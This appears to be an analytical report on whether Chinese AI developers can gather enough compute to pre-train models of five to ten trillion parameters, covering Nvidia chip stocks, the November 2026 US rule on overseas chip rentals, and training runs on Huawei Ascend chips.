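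Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued on a podcast that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. He is partly right, because pre-training divides well among chips and the H20 has plenty of memory. But a cluster of 200,000 H20s would have nearly seven times as many parts that could fail as one of 30,000 H100s, and training would take all of those H20s away from serving users, which is the work they do best.

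ByteDance is the company most likely to manage a training run of this size. It has 10,000 new H200s in addition to what is reportedly China's largest reserve of computing power. To reach 30,000 chips, it would need 20,000 H800s, about a sixth of all the H800s sold in China. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H800 has less memory and slower links, so the software would have to account for the H800's limits.

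ByteDance could also use the H200s alone. At 30 per cent utilization, 10,000 of them would take about 300 days to pre-train the ten-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens, and about 150 days to pre-train a five-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters. Tencent received the same number of H200s, so it could pre-train the smaller model in about five months without using its older chips.

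Alibaba is probably in a similar position. Washington cleared it to buy H200s, and Beijing reportedly told it that it could buy them for training, but Reuters did not say which companies had received 10,000 each. Alibaba must also keep many of its chips for customers of its large cloud business.

DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips is less clear. It trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and its parent company's A100s are now old. With 10,000 H200s, DeepSeek could pre-train its planned 8-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens in about 200 days, if the model activated the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro. Neither DeepSeek nor Beijing has confirmed that the company received any H200s. Without them, DeepSeek would have to rely more on rented chips or on its allocation from Huawei.

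Start-ups have much less chance of owning such a cluster. At the unofficial price, 30,000 H200s would cost about $3.4 billion. Even at the previous year's price, they would have cost $1.1 billion, at least five times what Zhipu or MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. A start-up could borrow the money, but it would still need a US export licence and the Chinese government's permission, and so far only large companies are known to have received H200s.

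A developer can train a large model without owning the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, and the start-up Moonshot found enough Nvidia chips to train K3. But if a start-up rents from a larger Chinese rival, that rival can take the chips back for its own models when the contract ends.

### The largest American sites

The largest American clusters are far bigger than any known group of Nvidia chips in China. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to the Institute for Progress. That is about 275,000 H100-equivalents, nine times the 30,000-chip cluster. At 30 per cent utilization, Colossus could have pre-trained the ten-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens in about 11 days.

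Grunewald made a similar comparison with the campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which will house more than 300,000 B300-equivalents. That is about as many as he had expected all of China to acquire in 2026, and twice the corrected figure.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they had 3 million, they would average 1 million each, about the same as all the Nvidia computing power in China, which ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else there share.

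## Computing rented abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer that can't gather 30,000 matching Nvidia chips at home can rent them in another country. ChinaTalk estimated that these rentals totalled about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than all the Nvidia computing power inside China. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for large rentals of this kind. If compute is still a bottleneck, losing this supply should delay Chinese models or make them worse.

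### How the rental market grew

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on selling them to China, according to National Law Review (2026). Companies built data centres there to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China, but Chinese companies that rented chips abroad got the same computing power with much less legal risk.

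The law was unclear about these rentals. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS didn't expressly state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only used it over the internet. It had also advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

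In May 2025, BIS told exporters to treat it as a red flag if a foreign data centre trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the customer might use the models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*. A red flag requires the exporter to ask more questions but doesn't ban the sale, and Chinese companies continued to rent computing abroad. BIS also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to license chip exports worldwide.

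### Who rents, and how much

Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate that Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research gave The Straits Times. ChinaTalk's figures imply 37 per cent. The Institute for Progress put the rented total at about a million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, but ChinaTalk had estimated the same total for the end of 2025. These are all rough estimates.

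Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The extra 1.8 million would be enough for sixty clusters of 30,000 H100s. It is also nearly five times the computing power that mainland China probably gained in 2026, according to the corrected version of Grunewald's forecast. So most of the capacity that Chinese companies lose to the rule may be capacity they had hoped to rent next year, rather than capacity they already use.

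Moonshot seems to depend on foreign data centres more than other Chinese developers do. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article. This would explain how a start-up got access to 20,000 Nvidia chips for one model when so few full-speed chips had reached mainland China legally.

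Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) This seems inconsistent with Alibaba's statement that it is training its next-generation Qwen on its own chips, unless Alibaba is switching to them or uses rented chips for other parts of the work.

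We know less about how much compute ByteDance rents, but one deal gives an idea of the scale. Before the rule, a borrower was seeking a $480 million loan to pay for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, The Straits Times reports. At $500,000 for an eight-chip server, the loan would buy about 7,700 B200s, as fast as about 17,000 H100s. At 30 per cent utilization, these chips could pre-train a ten-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens in just under six months. The deal covers only one site, and ByteDance might have wanted the chips for serving users rather than training.

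### What the rule requires

BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026), the announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies; Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

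The main clause requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The clause covers access by companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and by their foreign subsidiaries, so ByteDance could not avoid it by signing the contract through a company in Singapore.

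A seller also can't avoid it by asking no questions, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers and their owners, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese customer unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent them to Alibaba. It would need a licence, because BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia even though nobody has moved the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export.

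An operator can't stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link between them is only digital.

The rule also covers intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS counts a Chinese company as having access to the chips if a company from a third country rents them and trains a model for the Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides the finished model to the Chinese company. The last case is very broad. If a Singaporean start-up trained its own model on 1,000 rented H100s and then sold access to it in Shanghai, the data centre it rented from might need a licence.

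A separate clause requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are especially likely to pass chips on to prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption covers only the import, so an American cloud company could bring 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to rent them all to ByteDance.

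"Commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, are exempt from the main clause if they don't also generate new content and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This could be valuable to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations. The company could run more of its recommendation work abroad and use the chips this freed at home for training, if they were suitable. But the rule seems to contradict itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

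Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. They must obtain a licence by then, not just apply for one, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. In further guidance on December 1, BIS repeated the deadline for "some operators" and confirmed that it would consider each request case by case, according to Lin.

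The 90 days may not protect the largest arrangements. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals "contestable". Even so, the operator of a data centre built for one Chinese customer might hesitate to apply for a licence if applying could look like an admission that it should have had one for years.

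### What fits under the threshold

The table shows how much hardware a Chinese company could rent at one site without crossing 12 million aggregate TPP, based on National Law Review's figures for each chip.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 |
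| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 |

Together, 757 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. In a year they would do 7 × 10^24 useful operations at 30 per cent utilization, or slightly under 10^25 at 40 per cent. Even the larger figure is about an eighth of what a ten-trillion-parameter run needs.

| Pre-training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time at 30% utilization | Time at 40% utilization |
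|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 170 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K3, if on 35 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 trillion parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 3.9 × 10^25 | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 10 trillion parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10^25 | 11 years | 8.3 years |

So a Chinese company could still repeat the main training of DeepSeek's best 2024 model on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, but the main training of any of the planned models would require one.

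Newer chips such as the B200 could help if the developer trains with 4-bit numbers, as Nvidia mostly did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. TPP depends on bit length as well as speed, so the faster arithmetic would not use up more of the allowance. But even if 4-bit training were four times as fast, the ten-trillion-parameter run would still take two to three years.

Many experiments need only a few hundred chips, so a developer could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, run different experiments at each, and keep its best cluster in China for the final run. It couldn't combine the ten sites for one large run, because they would then share a workload and would probably count as linked.

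This depends on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all the Chinese customers of a data centre together, which AnJie Broad notes the rule doesn't settle. If the threshold applies to all of them together, ten Chinese start-ups sharing a site could have only about 75 H100s each.

Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing in Europe, a second person told Reuters. European data centres can still import Nvidia chips for ordinary customers, but the 12-million threshold applies there too, so Moonshot would gain little for a large run unless the operator got a licence. Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because it restricts exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company that tried to train a flagship model there would still be taking a large political risk, since the US government could close the gap at any time.

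### ByteDance's run and the February deadline

A six-month pre-training run on rented chips would have had to start by about August 17 to finish by February 17. A three-month run could have started as late as November 19, the day the rule took effect.

If ByteDance was already pre-training its model in early August, as the Financial Times reported, it should finish by early February, just before the deadline. If the run began in the autumn or hasn't started, as LatePost's account suggests, the deadline could fall during it.

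This matters only if ByteDance is using chips abroad, and no public report seems to say where the run is happening. ByteDance has at least 10,000 H200s and many older chips inside China, so it might not need rented ones for pre-training. But it also had a large data centre planned abroad, which suggests that it wanted more chips than it could get at home.

A training run in China could still suffer indirectly. If ByteDance loses rented chips that now serve users or run experiments, it will have to move that work to its own chips or do less of it. Finishing pre-training abroad before the deadline wouldn't solve everything, because the model would still need months of post-training, including reinforcement learning, which works best on the newest racks. Four GB300 racks are enough to cross the threshold.

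ByteDance could copy a half-trained model to a cluster in China and continue training there. A fast connection could move the 120 to 160 terabytes of training state in a few days. Finding enough free chips, and adapting the software if they were a different type, would be harder. ByteDance could probably finish the run, but it could lose weeks or months.

### Loans, deliveries and cancelled deals

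The rule affected lenders and suppliers almost at once. Bankers stopped work on the $480 million loan for the Malaysian data centre. A data-centre company repays such a loan from its customers' rent, which it may never receive if BIS refuses a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that the rule could also reduce the value of the collateral, which often includes the chips.

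At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries named in the rule. Chips already on their way did not need a new licence if the shipment was complete by December 21.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. The final training run for a ten-trillion-parameter model would cost about $95 million to $440 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed, so the deal might have covered the pre-training of a very large model. Moonshot declined to comment, and we don't know how long the contract would have lasted or what the company planned to use the chips for.

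These reactions are better evidence than executives' warnings because the companies gave up business. They show that the supply of rented computing is shrinking, but they don't by themselves show that Chinese developers needed it for better models, since a company might rent abroad only because it is cheaper or easier. However, Moonshot is now looking for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it would be unlikely to do if it had enough compute.

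It's less clear what will happen to the chips that Chinese companies already rent. If BIS refuses most of the licences, operators could have up to a million H100-equivalents to rent to other customers from late February. Some might sit idle for a while, but American AI companies are also short of compute and could take over much of the capacity. Chinese developers would then lose computing power while their rivals gained it, which would lower the relative quality of Chinese models more than the loss alone would.

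### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters reported on November 26 that two Chinese flagship models might be late. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release one of them, GLM-5.5, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4 the week of the report. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4. Zhipu had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the US rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

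The rule can't be why Zhipu missed its November date, because it took effect on November 19, when the model should have been almost ready, and existing rentals can continue until February. The same person said the delay so far was due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, but this explained only part of it. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

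Moonshot's case has more to do with compute. The company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to the person with knowledge of its operations. That person also said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027.

If development time depends only on compute, a gap twice as long means that Moonshot would lose about half of its compute. Hutong estimates that Chinese companies would lose about 30 per cent on average. That loss would stretch six months of work to about eight and a half, so the forecast is plausible for a company that relies on foreign data centres more than most. The forecast is about how long the next model would take, and nobody quoted in the story claims that Moonshot would be unable to train it.

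The delay may matter less than it seems. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If K4 comes out in mid-2027, it will follow K3 by a year, the same gap as between K2 and K3. On this schedule, Moonshot would lose an intermediate model like K2.5, or the chance to release K4 earlier.

The evidence for both delays is also thin. The explanation for Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's twelve-month estimate each come from one unnamed person. KIberblick and Lin repeat Reuters' account, so they don't confirm it independently. Neither company responded to Reuters. People inside a late project have some reason to blame Washington rather than their own mistakes, although a start-up preparing to sell shares would normally prefer that nobody talked about delays.

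Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects the measures against distillation to affect some labs sooner, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate models. He expects limits on rented computing to mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. GLM-5.5 doesn't fit this division well, since it is a flagship model and distillation safeguards have reportedly already slowed it.

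Safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot, according to the second person who spoke to Reuters. That person claimed Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own architectural changes.

Comparing Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu could provide a better test after February. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign chips, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to train on its processors. All three face the measures against distillation. If Moonshot slows down much more than the other two, the loss of rented computing is the likelier cause. If all three slow down about equally, the measures against distillation or something else may matter more. The comparison would still be imperfect, because trouble with Huawei's chips could also slow DeepSeek and Zhipu.

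### Doubts about enforcement and licensing

The rule requires licences for remote access rather than banning it, so its effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants. BIS normally refuses to let companies sell the fastest chips directly to China, but it has promised to judge applications for remote access case by case. If it grants many licences, Chinese developers would keep much of their present capacity. The United States government seems to have been divided over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale interprets the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule as a sign of that split. BIS will still have to decide on the licences.

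It's also uncertain whether BIS had the legal power to issue all of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate internet or cloud access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *house passes remote access security act to limit adversaries remote access to*. The bill has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

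BIS's support for the bill suggests that it thought it needed a new law. The rule is meant to avoid this problem by regulating the chips instead of the computing service. This works fairly well for new shipments, but less well for a data centre operator that bought its chips legally and has served the same Chinese customer for two years. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such an operator would break by continuing the service after February 17.

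BIS does have a strong practical threat, warning that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". A data-centre company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips would soon lose its other customers, so most large operators will probably comply even if they doubt the rule is lawful. BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports or requiring more licences, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

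Smaller operators with less to lose could be harder to control. They can hide a Chinese customer behind a company in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell whose model a chip is training. But a run on 30,000 chips is much harder to hide than one on 1,000, because it needs tens of megawatts of electricity and a supplier willing to sell that many chips without asking who will use them. Evasion is therefore more likely to help Chinese companies run experiments and serve users than pre-train a ten-trillion-parameter model.

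Beijing could also soften the effect of the rule by letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If their buyers already own them, these chips would replace about 60 per cent of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the government may not want to let them in. A scholar who advises it on AI policy told The Straits Times that he would rather see the American curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves".

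## Training on Chinese chips

If the US government refuses most licences for rented computing and Beijing keeps the H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese developers will have to train more of their models on chips designed in China, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. For a model of five to ten trillion parameters, the chips would have to run through months of pre-training without losing too much time to faults and delays. Chinese companies would also have to make enough of them.

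### LongCat-2.0

The best evidence that Chinese chips can complete a very large training run comes from the delivery company Meituan. Its model description, *LongCat-2.0*, states that the whole run took place on "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips but did not name the manufacturer.

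LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token on average, ranging from 33 to 56 billion depending on how complex the text is. Training it on more than 35 trillion tokens therefore took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro needed. A ten-trillion-parameter model that used the same share of its parameters per token as K3 would need about eight times as much compute for the same amount of text.

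Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. The safeguards it describes include using operations that give exactly the same result every time, which makes faults easier to find, and checking the chips' memory for random errors. Cunningham considers the account technically feasible, but outsiders can't verify it. Meituan has not published the utilization it achieved, how often chips failed or how much time it lost to restarts.

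The length of the run is also uncertain. Cunningham estimates that it took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least two million, or 40 days. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes by the browser company Tabbit, puts the run at more than a month, which fits either figure.

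If the run took 40 days, the cluster did about as much useful arithmetic as 10,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilization. At that pace it could pre-train a five-trillion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens in about five months, and a ten-trillion-parameter model in about ten. So if Meituan's account is right, a Chinese company already has enough domestic chips in one cluster to train a model of five trillion parameters, the smaller of the planned sizes, but ten months for the larger is probably too long for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals.

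Outsiders disagree about which chips Meituan used. Meituan said each had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham therefore rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and thinks the chips were probably the older 910B, which has 64. Others think they were 910Cs, partly because Meituan credited Huawei's communication software, as Tabbit reports.

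The disagreement may be about how to count chips. A 910C contains two processors ("dies") with 64 gigabytes of memory each. xyzlabs discusses this clue, among others, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, it had about 25,000 910Cs. The cluster's speed would be little different, because a 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package.

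### Post-training DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's CloudMatrix

According to xyzlabs, earlier projects on Chinese chips often trained a finished model further, which is easier than starting from random numbers as Meituan did. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives unusually detailed measurements from a more recent project of the easier kind. The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek V4-Pro further on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters to improve the model at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. V4-Pro's average score on operations research tests rose from 70 to 77 per cent.

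The team got only 11.67 per cent utilization with an openly available training recipe. To find out why, it timed each operation in a single training step. Communication between chips took 52.2 per cent of the time. Sending tokens to experts and back accounted for only 7.6 percentage points of this, because the CloudMatrix has fast links. Combining results from chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model took 25.2 points, and passing results from one group of layers to the next took 19.2.

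Limited memory caused part of this delay. Each die had only 64 gigabytes, so a simple way to fit the model was to split each layer across four dies, which then had to keep exchanging partial results. This may also be why Meituan found memory such a problem, even though 50,000 chips with 64 gigabytes each have far more memory in total than LongCat's parameters need.

The chips' matrix units were more than 80 per cent busy during ordinary matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the useful work. But V4 also uses sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. This took about a quarter of the computing time, and for most of that time the arithmetic units were idle while the chips gathered scattered data from memory. DeepSeek designed V4 partly to run on Huawei's chips, so even a model suited to serving users on a chip can be slow to train on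 it.

The team split the attention layers across two dies instead of four and kept the running averages of earlier gradients in the host computers' memory until the chips needed them. It also built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest kernels. These and other changes raised utilization to 34.22 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek got from Nvidia's H800s when it trained V3.

This is encouraging for pre-training, because part of the project was training the model on more text, which uses the same basic arithmetic. Huawei also reported about 30 per cent utilization when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends. But a company that pre-trains a model from scratch on 50,000 chips must keep many more of them working together for longer. It may also have to repeat much of the tuning, since the Shenzhen team's fixes were specific to V4's design.

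### DeepSeek's experience with Huawei

DeepSeek has had more trouble. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

V4 went better, although it's unclear how much of its training happened on Huawei's chips. Huawei said it supplied chips for some of the training, and Reuters reported the same. But Cunningham points out that "training" can also mean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and Huawei did not specify the stage. He thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

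Liang Wenfeng has told investors that DeepSeek will use more Huawei chips for training, according to The Information. If DeepSeek pre-trains its next large model on them, the run will be a useful test of whether Huawei has fixed the problems that stopped R2.

Liang reportedly told investors at another meeting, in July, that DeepSeek's Huawei allocation was about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After a transcript of the meeting leaked, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. This suggests that at least much of the transcript is genuine.

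These chips could help DeepSeek train a larger model even if it never uses them for pre-training, because moving even some users from Nvidia chips to Huawei ones would free Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham estimates that the Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day in practice, if most of the work went to the small V4-Flash model. He put demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, but it has probably grown since. OpenRouter alone handled 4.8 trillion tokens a day for V4.1-Flash in one week of October.

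### Four to one for serving, ten to one for training

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for serving users but too favourable to Huawei for pre-training. Serving often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. Nvidia's B300, the chip in its GB300 systems, can read about 8 terabytes a second, while the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip for this kind of work, can read 4. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 can serve about three times as many tokens as a 950DT, so Liang's ratio slightly underrates Huawei's chip for serving.

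In pre-training, the chip can use the parameters it reads for many tokens at once, so the speed of its arithmetic matters more. The GB300 is about five times as fast as the Ascend 950DT when both use the same number format, and Nvidia's more mature software lets it use a larger share of that speed. If the Nvidia chips ran at 40 per cent utilization and lost 5 per cent of their time to failures, while the Ascends ran at 30 per cent and lost 25 per cent, each Nvidia chip would do about 8.4 times as much training as each Ascend.

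Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten Chinese chips to match one Blackwell in training. At that rate, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells for pre-training. The ratio for reinforcement learning falls somewhere between those for inference and pre-training.

### How long a run would take

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The 49-day estimate fits a cluster that uses 16-bit numbers at 30 per cent utilization and makes progress 75 per cent of the time. At 16-bit precision, a 950DT's peak speed is about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half that of an H100.

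The table applies the same assumptions to the planned models. It assumes 35 trillion tokens for every model. The share of parameters that are active is taken from K3 for the five- and ten-trillion-parameter models and from V4-Pro for DeepSeek's.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Days on 50,000 950DTs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Cunningham's estimate) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 49 | 33 to 146 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 3.9 × 10^25 | about 80 | 55 to 235 |
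| DeepSeek's planned 8 trillion | 5.1 × 10^25 | about 105 | 70 to 310 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 7.8 × 10^25 | about 160 | 105 to 475 |

If we scale up Cunningham's K3 estimate by the number of active parameters instead, the ten-trillion-parameter run takes about 175 days. The figures differ because his total for K3 is slightly higher than the six-FLOP rule gives. By either estimate, the run would only just fit within the three to six months that pre-training usually takes. At the slow end of the range, it would take well over a year, with the cluster using less than 8 per cent of its peak speed for training.

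Lost time accounts for much of this uncertainty. Cunningham allows for a cluster that makes progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time. Meituan pre-trained an earlier model of 560 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, using a cluster that was available 98.48 per cent of the time, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). If 50,000 950DTs were available as often, the ten-trillion-parameter run would take about 120 days. But Meituan may have trained the earlier model on Nvidia chips, since it tested the finished model's speed on H800s.

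The 950DT is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek already uses for training, as with 16-bit ones. Using them could bring the 160 days down towards 80, although the chips would still have to wait for data from one another. The older 910C does not support this 8-bit format, but it is faster than the 950DT at 16-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 910Cs would need about 100 days with the same utilization and lost time.

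DeepSeek would take much longer with only its 16,000 chips. If they are 950s and it uses 16-bit numbers, it could pre-train its planned 2-trillion-parameter model in about 83 days, but the 8-trillion one would take about 11 months. Using 8-bit numbers might cut that to six or seven months. DeepSeek would need other chips to serve its users during training.

Huawei planned to start shipping the 950DT only in the last quarter of 2026, so ByteDance can't have started a ten-trillion-parameter run on a large cluster of them in August. If a company had 50,000 of the chips installed and working by February 2027, the 160-day run would end in July.

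### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined peak speed of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total computing power.

Epoch estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each supplier and how many chips that memory would support. The table uses Epoch's chip counts, and its last column is calculated from Epoch's total and the chips' relative speeds.

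| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

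The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the split is less certain. To estimate smuggling, Epoch looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China, and treated the unusual growth in their revenue as sales of smuggled HBM. Epoch calls this estimate highly speculative. If their revenue grew for other reasons, Huawei may have fewer 950DTs than the table shows.

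Half of the chips are 950PRs, which are less suitable for training. They have the same processor as the 950DT, but their memory delivers only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei designed them for the stage of serving when the model reads a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Pre-training also handles many tokens at once, so a developer could try it on 950PRs. But the Shenzhen team found that memory speed limited many operations in training V4 even on the 910C, whose memory is twice as fast.

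That leaves about 320,000 950DTs, enough for six clusters of 50,000. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 per chip, so the chips for one cluster would cost about $1 billion, less than a third of the $3.4 billion that 30,000 H200s would cost at unofficial prices. A large company could afford this, but Huawei would have to agree to supply that many chips to one customer.

If the final run uses a fifth of the total compute, the whole development programme for a ten-trillion-parameter model would occupy about 110,000 950DTs for a year under the same assumptions. If ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek each ran one such programme, they could use up Huawei's entire 2026 output of these chips, leaving none for serving users or for other companies. They could run some experiments on older Ascends or Nvidia chips, but according to Ho, buyers already wait more than a year for the newest chips.

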